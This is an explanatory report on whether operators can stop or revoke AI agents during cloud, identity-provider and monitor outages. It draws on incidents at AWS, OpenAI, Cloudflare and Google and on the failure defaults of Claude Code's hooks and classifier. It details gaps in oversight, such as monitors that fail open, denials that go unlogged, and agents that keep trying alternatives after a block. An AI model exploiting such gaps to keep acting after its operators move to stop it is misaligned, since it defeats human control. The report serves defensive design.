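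Ordinary user accounts had trouble signing in to the console in northern Virginia, as did companies that had set up AWS's central sign-in service there. Customers using an account's master credential, or certain links to their own company's sign-in system, also got errors when signing in to other regions, so an operator could have been locked out of the console for a region where everything else was working. Someone whose command-line credential had not yet expired would have had a better chance of sending a stop command.

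Customers who could not sign in might have turned to AWS's support service, but they couldn't open or update a support case until 2:40 am. The support service had moved to another region, as designed, and then consulted a system that holds customers' account information. AWS had set up the support service to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data, so the support service blocked legitimate users. Rules about failing open or closed usually assume that a broken check gives no answer, so a check on an AI agent that gave a wrong answer would not trigger them either.

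### OpenAI, December 2024

On 11 December 2024, engineers at OpenAI knew which program they had to remove but couldn't reach the tool for removing it. The program was a telemetry service, which collected measurements to help them monitor their Kubernetes control planes. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains that the service's settings made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and that each request used more resources in a larger cluster. With thousands of nodes sending them at once, the control planes of most of the large clusters went down.

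OpenAI had tested the service the day before, but on a cluster too small to show the problem. Nodes keep copies of recent DNS answers, so the company's services could still find one another for about 20 minutes after the control planes failed. This hid the problem while the rollout continued to more clusters.

Alerts went off at 3:13 pm, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16 pm, just as customers began to notice. Removing the service would normally have taken minutes, but it required the control plane, which the service had overloaded. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm, 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38 pm.

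The engineers simultaneously shrank the clusters so that fewer nodes sent requests, blocked network access to the Kubernetes administrative interfaces to stop new requests, and gave the API servers more capacity to handle pending requests. Together, these measures restored enough control to remove the service. OpenAI doesn't report which helped most.

ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products went down too, so this was mainly a case of the AI and its controls failing together. OpenAI attributes this to DNS, which it says needs the Kubernetes control plane. In *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (2024), Mauskop, an engineer at the hosting company Render, partly disagrees. He argues that DNS servers need the control plane's API server only when they start up, and can otherwise answer from memory. He suspects that OpenAI ran its DNS servers on the same machines as the control plane, so that the overload,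 or the attempt to add capacity, restarted them. Render had made this mistake itself in 2022 and then moved its DNS servers elsewhere. When a telemetry service overwhelmed several of its control planes in May 2024, its customers' software kept running.

OpenAI promised to make a similar separation, so that its models could run longer without a control plane. It also promised "break-glass" emergency access that would let engineers reach the API servers in any circumstances. Both are sensible, but if OpenAI makes the separation before it has emergency access, an overload like the one that took its models down in 2024 could leave them running unsupervised, with engineers still locked out.

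OpenAI's later incident reports reveal little about its progress on the emergency access tool it promised in December 2024. In June 2025, an automatic update restarted the network software on many of its GPU servers and wiped their routing rules, essentially the same failure Datadog had two years earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that recovery took longer because it had no break-glass tooling for restoring the servers' connections. Engineers therefore still lacked one kind of emergency access six months after the promise, though this was a different tool from the one promised, so the incident doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

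The following month, a faulty change to a control plane disrupted one of OpenAI's models and ChatGPT's search. The control plane was mainly for low-priority work but also managed some production models, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*. On 23 July 2026, a cloud provider's network maintenance disrupted traffic into and out of a whole region. In response, OpenAI planned more failover between regions, automatic rerouting of traffic and recovery exercises. Neither OpenAI's report on this outage nor the one from June 2025 mentions whether engineers now have emergency access to the API servers. OpenAI may have added this access without announcing it.

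### Two failures at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that filters and forwards traffic for websites. Customers change their settings through its control plane, which in 2023 ran mainly in three data centres in Oregon. The largest lost power on 2 November that year. Prince (2023) reports in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* that the control plane and analytics systems failed while traffic continued to flow through the network as usual.

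An electrical fault had cut off both the grid supply and all ten generators. The batteries should have lasted about ten minutes but started failing after four. Employees of the company that ran the building said that somebody had to restart the generators by hand, that the door-access system had no battery backup, and that the overnight staff consisted of security guards and a technician about a week into the job. Cloudflare could not reach its routers there through its out-of-band route, a separate connection meant for such outages, so it sent a team to the building.

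The other two data centres were supposed to take over. Cloudflare had tested switching off each of them, and both together, but had tested switching off only part of the third. It therefore missed that some services at the other two sites needed two log-processing systems that existed only at the third. Cloudflare moved the affected services to Europe, and most of the control plane was stable again by 17:57 UTC, a little over six hours after the failure. The same building lost power again less than five months later, according to Cloudflare's *Major data center power failure (again)*.

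During the outage, customers kept the protection they had already set up but at times couldn't change it. If the retailer had used Cloudflare to control its agent's traffic, a block it added the day before would have kept working, but an attempt to add one that afternoon might have failed.

Cloudflare's other failure began on 5 December 2025, when staff tried to turn off an internal tool for testing security rules. The tool itself did not affect customers. Staff followed the standard procedure and used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a rule. Cloudflare had used the switch many times, but never on an "execute" rule, which triggers another group of rules. According to Cloudflare (2025), the switch correctly skipped the rule, but another piece of code then tried to read results that did not exist and crashed.

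During Cloudflare's outage on December 5, 2025, websites accounting for about 28% of the traffic it serves returned errors for about 25 minutes. The bug had been in the code for years. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) discusses the episode under the heading "Burned by a system designed to improve reliability". Cloudflare was not responding to an emergency when it used the kill switch, but the switch used a channel that reaches every server within seconds, as an emergency might require.

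A similar bug could easily exist in a group of AI agents. If an operator stops one agent while another is waiting for its results, what happens next depends on code that perhaps nobody has run. Testing the stop command on a single agent with no others depending on it would not cover this case.

Cloudflare had also suffered a longer outage on 18 November 2025. In both outages, its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). In November, customers could not sign in because they first had to pass Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which was down. Those who were already signed in, or who held a token for sending commands directly, still had access.

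Unlike OpenAI, Cloudflare has described in some detail the emergency access it later built. Previously, only a few people could use its emergency routes, which reached few tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had set up backup ways of authorising staff for 18 important services, and more than 200 people had practised using them in a drill on 7 April. But each extra route into a system is one more that the company must guard against attackers. Cloudflare now also releases most changes to its settings gradually, including the kind that caused the December outage.

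### Stopping without the control plane

AWS's *Data and control planes for zonal autoshift* recommends building recovery mechanisms on the data plane wherever possible. The same advice suits a stop mechanism, which can be put in at least three places.

An operator who can log in to an instance can shut it down from inside, as long as the login does not depend on the sign-in system that has failed. According to AWS's *Stop and start Amazon EC2 instances*, the "shutdown" and "poweroff" commands stop the instance by default, whereas "halt" suspends the processor but leaves the instance listed as running. Because the operating system closes its own programs, shutting down from inside should have ended an agent even on a host that had lost its lease in October 2025. AWS's records might have been wrong for a while, because the lease also keeps them up to date with shutdowns from inside.

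Kubernetes makes this harder because the kubelet is designed to keep its pods running. If an operator kills the agent's process, the kubelet may start it again. Restarting the kubelet doesn't help either, because the pods keep running without it, as Kubernetes' *What Happens After A Node Restart* explains. Rebooting the node does stop them, and they stay stopped while the node is cut off, because the kubelet can't reach the API server to get its list of pods to start. (Static pods, which the kubelet manages by itself, are an exception.) Once the connection returns, the agent can start again, so the operator has to delete its pod from the control plane's records before then. A reboot also stops everything else on the node, which may include the monitor.

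Another place for a stop control is the network between the agent and its tools. The retailer could put a gateway, a server that passes on or refuses requests, in front of its customer database and control the gateway without going through AWS's control plane. Closing the gateway would stop the deletions even if the agent's machine didn't respond to any command. OpenAI's engineers did something similar when they blocked access to their overloaded API servers. With the gateway closed, the agent could still work on anything stored on its own machine and use any tool that the gateway doesn't cover.

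The retailer could also prepare a stop in advance. Before each deletion, the agent's program would read a small file containing either "run" or "stop", and the operator would halt the agent by changing the file. AWS classifies reading and writing stored files as data plane operations, so this doesn't require the control plane. The program can also finish merging one pair of accounts before it stops, which a sudden shutdown might prevent. This method only works if the program is running properly, since one that has crashed halfway or got stuck in a loop may never reach the next check.

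The place where the file is stored can also fail. If the retailer had kept its setting in DynamoDB in northern Virginia, then for more than two and a half hours that October night, a program opening a new connection could not have read it. Some customers had copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions. They could still change those copies, but the changes were slow to reach Virginia. An operator could have written "stop" in Oregon while an agent in Virginia was unable to read it.

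The designer therefore has to decide what the program does when it can't read the file. Cloudflare's new policy for its own network is to "fail stale", which means using the last setting known to be good. That suits a website's traffic filter, but the last known value of an agent's stop setting will nearly always be "run", so the agent would keep running through the outage with its stop disabled. If the program treats an unreadable file as "stop" instead, the retailer loses some hours of work whenever the storage fails, which matters little when the job is deleting duplicate accounts.

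## Sign-in systems and the revoking of an AI's permissions

The retailer can also halt its agent by revoking the agent's permissions. The program may then keep running all night, but it won't delete anything because the customer database rejects its requests. This works even if nobody knows which machine the agent is on, and it also covers any copies that use the same identity. But it depends on the identity provider and on every service that accepts the provider's credentials.

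### How an agent gets and loses access

When the agent's program starts, it proves its identity to the provider, usually with a stored secret or certificate. The provider returns an access token, a piece of signed text that names the agent, lists its permissions and gives an expiry time. The program attaches the token to each request and automatically asks for a new one when the token expires.

Many companies use Microsoft's identity provider, Entra, for both staff and software. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on a blog of the security firm ERNW, explains that most services check Entra's tokens without contacting Entra. They verify the signature and read the permissions and expiry time from the token itself. If an administrator disables an account, Entra stops issuing tokens to it, but services may keep accepting its last token for up to 90 minutes.

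Some other providers issue tokens that are only reference numbers, which the service has to look up with the provider. If the service does this on every request, a revocation takes effect at the next request, and an outage of the provider immediately stops the agent and all other users. Entra doesn't offer this because Microsoft considers so many lookups too expensive, according to Insinuator.

When tokens are checked locally, an outage of the provider can lock out the administrator while the agent keeps working. The agent already has a token and needs nothing more from the provider until that token expires. The administrator may have to sign in from scratch, with a password and a second factor, and then change a record, and each of these steps needs the provider.

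### A one-hour token and a 24-hour token

Suppose the provider fails just after the agent renews its token, and the agent deletes one account a second. It could delete 3,600 accounts before a one-hour token expires, or 86,400 before a 24-hour token does. The token's lifetime is the longest the agent can act after revocation becomes impossible, provided nothing renews the token during the outage.

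Some providers have a backup system that renews tokens during an outage. Some also send revocation notices so that services refuse a token before it expires. The table shows how long the agent could act after noon if the outage lasts six hours and the operator revokes its access as soon as the provider is back. L is the token's lifetime and D is the length of the outage.

| Arrangement | Longest time | One-hour token | 24-hour token |
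|---|---|---|---|
| Local checks, no backup | L | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Local checks, backup renews tokens | D + L | 7 hours | 30 hours |
| Revocation notices, no backup | The shorter of L and D | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Revocation notices, backup renews tokens | D | 6 hours | 6 hours |

If the agent's access is ended by notices, delivering them adds some minutes. The seven-hour figure applies if the backup renews the token just before six o'clock, which gives the agent another hour of access.

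With local checks and no backup, the outage doesn't prolong the agent's access, because the token would have lasted just as long if the provider had been working and the operator had revoked access at noon. Every agent on one-hour tokens loses access within the hour, so the outage acts as a slow, unintended stop. A backup removes that stop. When the provider returns, an agent that has lost access can renew its token within seconds, so the operator has to block the renewal before then.

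The UK's Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* limits tokens to one hour for a similar reason. If tokens lasted eight hours and somebody stole one, the ministry could not end the session until the eight hours were up.

### Longer tokens in Entra

Microsoft experimented with shorter-lived tokens but found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. It then introduced continuous access evaluation, under which a token can last up to 28 hours instead of one. To compensate, Entra notifies services of certain events, such as an administrator disabling an account or revoking a user's sessions. Microsoft aims for these notices to take effect almost immediately but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Changes to a user's groups, or to the policies that govern access, can take up to a day, but an operator can speed them up by also revoking the user's sessions.

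Longer-lived tokens let people and software keep working during an Entra outage, but cutting off access early then depends on revocation notices. If an outage also stops those notices, a token remains valid until it expires, which may be more than a day later.

The notices also reach few services. ERNW's researchers were able to inspect tokens for 740 Microsoft services, and only 33 (about 4.5%) showed support for the notices. Azure Storage, Azure Key Vault (which holds passwords and keys) and Azure Resource Manager (which takes commands to create and change cloud resources) showed none, and an agent might well use all three. Other companies have no public way to build the notices into their own services, so the retailer can't add them to its database. However, only seven of the 33 services issued the longer tokens, so most tokens still expired within about 90 minutes.

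Where the notices worked, SharePoint and Teams mostly rejected a revoked token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes. These times are rough because they come from only three measurements of each case.

Those measurements concerned user accounts, and software has had less protection. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities (preview)*, the preview for software covered only Microsoft Graph, and developers had to opt in. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a test in which an application's token could still be used to send requests after the application's identity was deleted. More recently, Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) described a command that marks an application as compromised,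 after which Entra revokes its access. This works only if the application's tokens support the notices, so an administrator needs to check that before an emergency.

### Entra's backup system

Entra has had a backup authentication system since 2021. According to Virtualization Review (2026), it runs on separate infrastructure and network paths and always handles a small share of sign-ins, which tests whether it works. During an outage, it can keep existing sessions going, but administrators can't create accounts or change group membership. Disabling an agent also changes the directory, so administrators probably couldn't do that either.

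The backup covers users who signed in to the same application from the same device within the last three days and don't have to enter their credentials again. An administrator who opens the control panel every two weeks would not be covered. The backup also covers managed identities, which Azure manages so that developers don't have to store a password, but not software registered as an ordinary "service principal".

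An agent with a managed identity can therefore get fresh tokens throughout an Entra outage, whereas one with an ordinary service principal loses access when its token expires. The preview of revocation notices also did not cover managed identities, which puts such an agent in the table's D + L row. A developer may well choose a managed identity for good reasons, such as convenience and avoiding stored passwords, without realising that the choice also determines whether the agent can keep its access throughout an outage.

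A setting called "resilience defaults" also affects user sessions, including those in which an agent acts on a user's behalf. It determines what the backup does when it can't check something an access policy depends on, such as the user's current role. The setting is on by default, and the backup then relies on information from the start of the session, so a user who has since lost a role may still get the access that went with it. If an administrator turns the setting off, the backup refuses access when it can't make the check.

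Turning off resilience defaults in Microsoft's sign-in system can lock out the administrators who want to stop a powerful agent during an outage, even though it seems the safer choice for such an agent. The backup system can't check group membership, so if a policy applies to a group, it blocks everyone from the applications that the policy covers. Microsoft suggests applying such policies to individual users instead. Customers can't test the result in advance, and Microsoft's monthly tests of the backup don't cover every customer's set-up each time.

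Insinuator recommends requiring users to sign in again at set intervals, because this also brings the lifetime of the 28-hour tokens back to 60 to 90 minutes. Microsoft lists this requirement among the policies that reduce the backup's coverage. Both effects are welcome for an agent's sessions, but the reduced coverage is a drawback for an administrator's, so agents and administrators need separate policies.

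### One place to change permissions in AWS

AWS manages permissions for all its commercial regions from a single control plane in northern Virginia, the region that appears most often in its list of major outages. Each region checks requests against its own read-only copy of the permissions. If the retailer's agent runs in Frankfurt, it could therefore keep making requests during a Virginia outage that prevents the retailer from removing its permissions.

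AWS says that if a region loses contact with this control plane, customers may be unable to add, change or remove permissions, and recent changes may not have reached the region. It says software can still obtain new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours. An agent that renews its credentials just before that period ends could therefore act for more than a day. If it uses a permanent access key, which AWS advises against for users, the key works indefinitely.

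Shorter delays have occurred in practice. DevelopersIO reproduces an AWS status message about an incident in which permission changes were slow to reach four regions for more than three hours, while existing credentials worked normally. Google Cloud lists an incident on 5 June 2022 in which changes to permissions and groups were slow to spread worldwide for nearly four hours. An operator who revoked an agent's access during either incident might have seen the change recorded while the agent kept using its old permissions.

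Companies can get around this problem by writing the rule in advance. AWS's *Appendix A* recommends that they leave their policies alone during an outage and have their own identity provider attach labels, called session tags, to each sign-in. AWS suggests this for granting emergency powers, but it could also restrict an agent. A policy might allow deletions only in sessions labelled "may delete", and the retailer could then block deletions in new sessions by no longer issuing the label. This requires no change to permissions in AWS, but the agent's current session keeps its label until it ends, and the retailer's identity provider has to be working.

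### Google, December 2020

On 14 December 2020, Google's sign-in system failed worldwide for 47 minutes. The fault began in the User ID Service, which keeps a unique identifier for every Google account and handles login credentials. In October, engineers had registered the service with a new system for allocating storage but left parts of the old one in place. The old system wrongly reported that the service was using no storage. Automated tools cut the service's allowance only after a grace period ended. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* quotes Google's explanation that its safety checks didn't cover zero reported use for a single service.

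The account database could then no longer record changes, and its data soon went out of date. As a security measure, the User ID Service rejects requests when it detects outdated data, so it failed closed. This rule is sensible because old records could lead the service to admit an account that somebody disabled an hour earlier, but it also meant that Google could not verify its users.

GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020) combines Google's timeline with its own. The cut took effect at 11:43 UTC, and Google's engineers had identified the cause and a possible fix by 12:08. They tried the fix in one data centre at 12:22 and applied it everywhere at 12:27. Error levels were back to normal at 12:33.

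Many of Google's internal users and tools received errors similar to those its customers saw, which delayed the company's announcements, according to Google's preliminary statement, reproduced in IsDown's *Google Cloud Infrastructure Components Incident #20013* (2020). GitLab, a software company that runs on Google's cloud, could not open a support ticket to report the problem because that also required signing in to Google.

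All of Google's office applications that required a login were down, including Gmail and Calendar. About 15% of requests to Google's cloud storage failed, but only about 4% of requests to the control plane of its Kubernetes service did. SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) reports that nearly all workloads could not send measurements to Google's monitoring service. An AI agent running in one of those workloads would have lost any tool that needed a Google login. If its tools belonged to other companies, it could have kept working through the outage while its operator's dashboard received no measurements. An operator who already had a working credential had a fair chance of getting a stop command through to Kubernetes, but one who first had to sign in to the console probably didn't.

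In March 2020, Google's permission system returned errors for three and a half hours and had stale data for about 14 hours (Google Cloud, 2020). A system that keeps working from stale data disrupts fewer customers than one that stops, but it may continue to accept a permission that somebody has removed.

### Off switches in identity products for agents

Identity companies have begun to sell products that give each AI agent its own identity, so an administrator can see what the agent has access to and turn it off without disabling an employee's account. Microsoft's version, Entra Agent ID, became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026). Its competitor Okta was due to release Okta for AI Agents on 30 April.

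In Entra, an administrator can disable a single agent or the "blueprint" a company used to make a family of agents. A broader policy can block tokens for every agent identity in the company. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes these as ways to stop an agent from getting tokens, so a token the agent already holds may keep working. Agents made with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools may not have agent identities, and the broader policy doesn't block those that lack them. Microsoft also warns that if a company disables agent identities, some Microsoft products may use ordinary software identities instead, which lack the tracking and controls designed for agents. An agent could therefore keep running with less oversight after an operator disables its identity.

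Okta (2026) advertised a "kill switch" that can "instantly revoke all access tokens". Okta's support page describes a slower process, in which an administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and its authorisation server by hand. The agent then can't get new tokens, but existing ones stay valid until they expire or the administrator explicitly revokes them. Nothing triggers the switch automatically, and Okta tells customers who need a fast response to set up their own alerts and written procedures.

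In both products, the provider that issues the agent's tokens also runs the off switch. A switch bought from another company may still depend on that provider. For example, Rencore's *Automations for Microsoft Agent 365* includes a "kill switch" that changes a setting in Entra, so it needs Entra to be working.

Sharing a sign-in provider between an agent and its shutdown switch is less dangerous if the agent's tokens are short-lived and no backup renews them, because an outage that disables the switch also cuts off the agent within the hour. Okta promotes short-lived tokens for agents, but its product can also give an agent stored secrets, such as a password for an older system. A password normally works until somebody changes it, so an agent that has already received one could keep using it after Okta fails.

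Okta also lets companies keep their existing provider for staff sign-ins. If the retailer's administrators sign in to Okta through Entra, an Entra outage could lock them out of the switch while Okta continues to issue tokens to the agent. The agent would then keep running unsupervised, whereas an outage at a single provider handling both might have stopped it. At least one administrator therefore needs a way into Okta that doesn't pass through Entra.

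### Break-glass accounts

A break-glass account is an emergency login that a company sets up in advance for when normal sign-in fails. AWS advises creating the user, attaching the permissions, setting the password and producing the access key beforehand, then locking the credentials in a physical or virtual vault. Creating the user during the emergency, or waiting until then to give an existing user administrator powers, fails when the permission control plane is down because both steps depend on it.

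The emergency account also has to be independent of the sign-in provider whose outage it is meant to cover. If staff normally reach AWS through Entra, an emergency user created directly in AWS will still work when Entra is down. An emergency account in Entra itself helps if a badly written policy locks everyone out, but it is much less useful in an Entra outage, because probably nobody will have used it in the last three days.

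Smaller dependencies can also block emergency sign-in. The password may be in an online vault that staff open through the same failed provider, which is a reason to keep it in a physical safe. In some AWS network failures, a user may have to sign in at a regional address, and certain security keys may not work as a second factor. In October 2025, console sign-in failed for such users in northern Virginia, so it makes sense to keep an access key in the safe with the password.

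An emergency user who has signed in still can't remove the agent's permissions if AWS's permission control plane is down. They can try to shut down the agent's machine, close the gateway in front of the database or disable the agent's account in the database. The emergency user therefore needs permission to do these things, and somebody should test them beforehand.

An emergency credential is a considerable security risk because it is powerful and long-lived, and it has to bypass some of the checks that would normally catch a thief. The theft of an access key may go unnoticed until somebody uses the key. The retailer can reduce the risk by limiting the account to stopping and blocking things, requiring two people to open the safe, and sending an alert whenever anyone signs in. However, a limited account may lack a permission that is needed in the next emergency.

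These precautions are also weakest during an outage, when the alert may not arrive and a sign-in to the emergency account looks normal. Changing a user's password in AWS also requires the permission control plane. If a thief uses the emergency credential while that control plane is down, the company may be unable to revoke it, just as it may be unable to revoke the agent's credential.

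## Filters and monitors that check an AI as it acts

Stopping a machine or revoking a permission helps only after somebody has noticed a problem. Filters and live monitors are meant to detect problems, and some can also block an action themselves. They are software, so they crash, stall and return errors, and the agent's program then has to handle the action that was waiting to be checked. A default setting usually determines how, and the company using the agent may never have looked at it.

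### Checks before an action and checks after it

Some checks can stop an action before it happens, while others review it afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers both through "hooks", which are checks that customers can attach to run automatically at set points in the agent's work. A hook can be a script, a call to a web service or a question put to a language model. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook that runs before the agent uses a tool can block that use, while one that runs afterwards can only send the agent a comment, because the tool has already run.

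If a gate fails, the program has to either hold the action or let it through. A review runs after the action, so if it fails, the most the program can do is hold the next one. Claude Code has a hook that runs after each batch of tool calls and can stop the agent before it calls the model again. If the retailer's agent deleted accounts in batches of fifty, a review of this kind could limit the damage to fifty accounts, provided the agent also stopped whenever the review failed.

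Even a working review can lag behind the agent. For example, Claude Code writes its transcript file with a delay, so a hook that reads the file may miss the latest messages.

Claude Code can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a helper that works separately and sends back a report. A classifier (here, a separate AI model that judges actions) reviews the subagent's work before the main agent reads the report. According to Anthropic, if the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. During an outage, checking therefore passes from the classifier to the agent that asked for the work.

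### Hooks that let the action through

Suppose the retailer had built its agent on Claude Code and added a hook that sends every proposed deletion to a validation service. If the service has crashed, the connection fails at once. Claude Code records an error and applies the agent's ordinary permission rules to the deletion. Those rules may still require a person's approval, but a company that relies on a hook to catch bad deletions has probably set the rules to allow deletions without approval.

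If the service hangs, Claude Code by default waits ten minutes, then cancels the hook and lets the deletion continue, as it does when the service crashes. With a ten-minute wait for each, four hundred deletions would take nearly three days, which leaves plenty of time to notice. A crash is more dangerous here because all four hundred could finish in minutes.

Errors in the hook itself are also easy to miss. A script that exits with code 2 blocks the action, but one that exits with code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, normally doesn't. If somebody mistypes the script's file name, the hook never runs. Claude Code shows a notice in the transcript when this happens, but probably nobody is watching while an agent works overnight. Anthropic advises customers to watch for the notice the first time they use a hook.

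This default has existed since at least July 2025, when Anthropic listed exit codes other than 0 and 2 as non-blocking. Version 2.1.295, from autumn 2026, added a setting that blocks the action when a hook fails, but customers have to turn it on for each hook. The setting is available for hooks that run a command or call a web address, but not for hooks that query a language model directly. A company that wants an AI monitor to fail closed could call the model from a script and apply the setting to the script.

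The default also has surprising exceptions. On a Windows computer without Git Bash, a program for running Unix-style scripts, a hook that runs before a tool call can block the call if the hook fails. If somebody later installs Git Bash for an unrelated reason, the same hook may start to fail open, letting the call proceed. A customer who wants a particular behaviour should therefore set it explicitly, even if the default is already right.

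Blocking isn't always safer, either. One kind of hook runs when the agent is about to finish and can block it, sending it back to work if, for example, it hasn't tested its changes. If such a hook broke and failed closed, the agent could never finish, so Anthropic's new setting has no effect on hooks of this kind.

### A classifier that blocks when it can't decide

Claude Code's auto mode fails in the opposite direction. It replaces most requests for a person's approval with a classifier's verdict, and it is now the starting mode on several of Anthropic's plans. Anthropic's *Error reference* described three ways the classifier could fail as of May 2026:

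- If the classifier's model is overloaded, auto mode does not approve the action, and the agent usually tries again by itself.
- If the classifier's answer is unreadable, auto mode blocks the action.
- If the conversation has grown too long for the classifier, Claude Code asks a person to decide. A run with no person attached aborts, because the conversation would only get longer.

During a classifier outage, the agent can still read, search and edit most files in its working directory, because these actions skip the classifier even when it is working. The outage reduces the agent's powers but doesn't quite make it read-only, so it could still overwrite a good file in its own project with a bad one.

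Failing closed blocks the action but doesn't stop the agent. When the classifier blocks something, the agent tries an alternative, according to Anthropic. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. An unattended agent could spend a long outage trying actions it can't take, or it could finish only the parts of a job that need no approval, which might leave the retailer with half-merged accounts.

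AI models have become good at carrying on through technical faults. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and made tool calls, logins and other requests fail 20% of the time. Most of the models completed nearly as many tasks as they did without the faults. Customers want this persistence, but it also means that an operator can't count on an agent to give up when the systems around it start to fail.

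Some of auto mode's denials are hard to see. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the user and adds the action to a list of recent denials. When the classifier's answer is unreadable, or a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request, Claude Code still blocks the action but doesn't notify the user or add it to the list. Somebody who looks only at the list could miss that the monitor is broken.

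### Filters on a model's text

The same choice arises with filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Microsoft's filter for the models on its Azure cloud runs the prompt and the answer through classifiers that rate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity. Microsoft also monitors separately for misuse of the service, so some review may still happen afterward if a customer's filter fails.

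In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, on OpenAI's forum, a developer posted a reply from January 2024 that shows what an Azure-style filter did in one such failure. The model had returned an answer, but the space for the filter's results contained an error with the message "The contents are not filtered". The filter had failed open and reported it. This is one user's record from nearly three years ago, so it doesn't establish what Azure's filter does today. But it shows a weakness in this way of reporting a failure, because the answer arrived in the normal form and a program that never checked the filter's results would have used it like any other.

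By contrast, a problem with Google's Gemini filter in February 2026 caused many requests to return errors for just under two hours. The table compares these cases with Claude Code's defaults.

| Check | What happens when it fails | Direction | Date or version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hook before a tool call | The call moves on to the ordinary permission rules | Open | November 2026; optional blocking from 2.1.295 |
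| Hook function in an agent built with Anthropic's development kit | A timeout blocks the call | Closed | November 2026 |
| Hook before a change of model | A timeout blocks the change | Closed | November 2026 |
| Auto mode's classifier, overloaded or unreadable | No approval, but reads and most local edits continue | Closed | May 2026 |
| Auto mode's classifier, conversation too long | A person decides, or an unattended run aborts | Closed | May 2026 |
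| Classifier's review of a subagent's work | The report arrives with a note to verify it | Open, with a warning | November 2026 |
| Request for approval of a very destructive deletion | Denial after two minutes without an answer | Closed | From 2.1.281 |
| Azure-style filter on GPT-4 | The answer arrived, marked as unfiltered | Open, in one case | January 2024 |
| Google's filter for Gemini | Many requests returned errors | Closed, for those requests | February 2026 |

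Seven of the nine rows describe a single company's product, which fails open in some cases and closed in others. The operator therefore has to know which check has failed and how, and knowing only that a company "fails closed" is of little use. Claude Code's version number rose by more than a hundred between July and November 2026, so the results of testing these defaults in the spring may no longer hold.

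### Why operators let checks fail open

A system that fails closed holds up actions while its monitor is down, so the product can be no more reliable than the monitor. Suppose a monitor checks two million actions a day and is down 0.1% of the time. About 730,000 actions a year would then arrive during outages. If one action in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor would have caught it, failing open would let through about seven harmful actions a year, while failing closed would hold up about 730,000 harmless ones.

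On these invented figures, failing closed is worthwhile if preventing one harmful action is worth more than avoiding 100,000 delays. If a delay costs one cent, the harmful action has to cost more than $1,000. More generally, with p as the share of actions that are harmful, H as the cost of a harmful action and C as the cost of holding up a harmless one, failing closed is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

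For a chatbot that suggests recipes, H is small, so failing open is reasonable. An agent that can delete a customer database could easily have an H large enough to justify failing closed. C and H also depend on how long the outage lasts. Most people will tolerate a minute's delay, but a hospital that has to wait six hours for its AI may suffer more harm from the block than from anything the monitor would have caught.

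The formula doesn't cover what happens when the monitor comes back online. If a fail-closed monitor has held up 80,000 actions in an hour, the agents may resend them all at once. In a similar case in June 2025, tasks that were restarting overloaded Google's database. Claude Code waits longer between each retry of a failed request, which spreads the load, and stops after ten retries.

Delay matters even when nothing is broken, because each classifier check adds a trip to a server before the action can run. A short time limit keeps the agent fast, but slow answers then count as failures. Heavy traffic will therefore block harmless work if the check fails closed, or let actions through unchecked if it fails open, even though dashboards would not show an outage.

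False alarms also discourage operators from blocking every action during an outage, because a team that already gets complaints about wrongly blocked actions won't be keen to block more. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may sometimes block harmless actions and allow risky ones. At two million actions a day, a false-alarm rate of just 1% would mean 20,000 wrongly blocked actions.

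Cost may also lead a company to buy only one monitor, let it fail open and hope that outages are short. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* notes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm the people who use it. A standby monitor adds to the cost. For low-stakes work, relying on a single monitor that fails open may be the right decision, as long as the company makes it deliberately.

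### Between open and closed

Partnership on AI suggests matching the checks to an action's stakes, how reversible it is, and how much freedom the agent has. It counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. The retailer could therefore let its agent keep looking for duplicate accounts while the monitor is down, but hold the deletions until the monitor is back.

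This works only if the retailer can sort the actions without relying on the monitor. If it used the same AI classifier to decide which actions were risky enough to check, an outage that stopped the checks would also stop the sorting. A fixed list would be cruder but would still work. The retailer could also give the agent separate credentials for reading and deleting, and have the gateway in front of the database refuse the deleting credential whenever the monitor isn't responding.

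Auto mode uses some of these ideas. Before calling the classifier, Claude Code checks the action against the customer's own rules, which can allow it, deny it or require a person's approval. Most of these rules take effect without the classifier, so a rule against deleting a certain folder should still hold when the classifier's model is overloaded. Anthropic recommends such a rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee, because a limit the user set in conversation can be lost to the classifier if Claude Code later shortens the conversation to save space.

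A stricter mode allows only actions that need no approval or that the customer has approved in advance, and automatically denies everything else. It would make a good fallback for an agent whose monitor has failed. But a simple list of approved actions can't be used to separate sensible deletions from mistaken ones, so the customer has to leave almost everything dangerous off it, and the agent gets less done. That is tolerable for a few hours but would be frustrating permanently.

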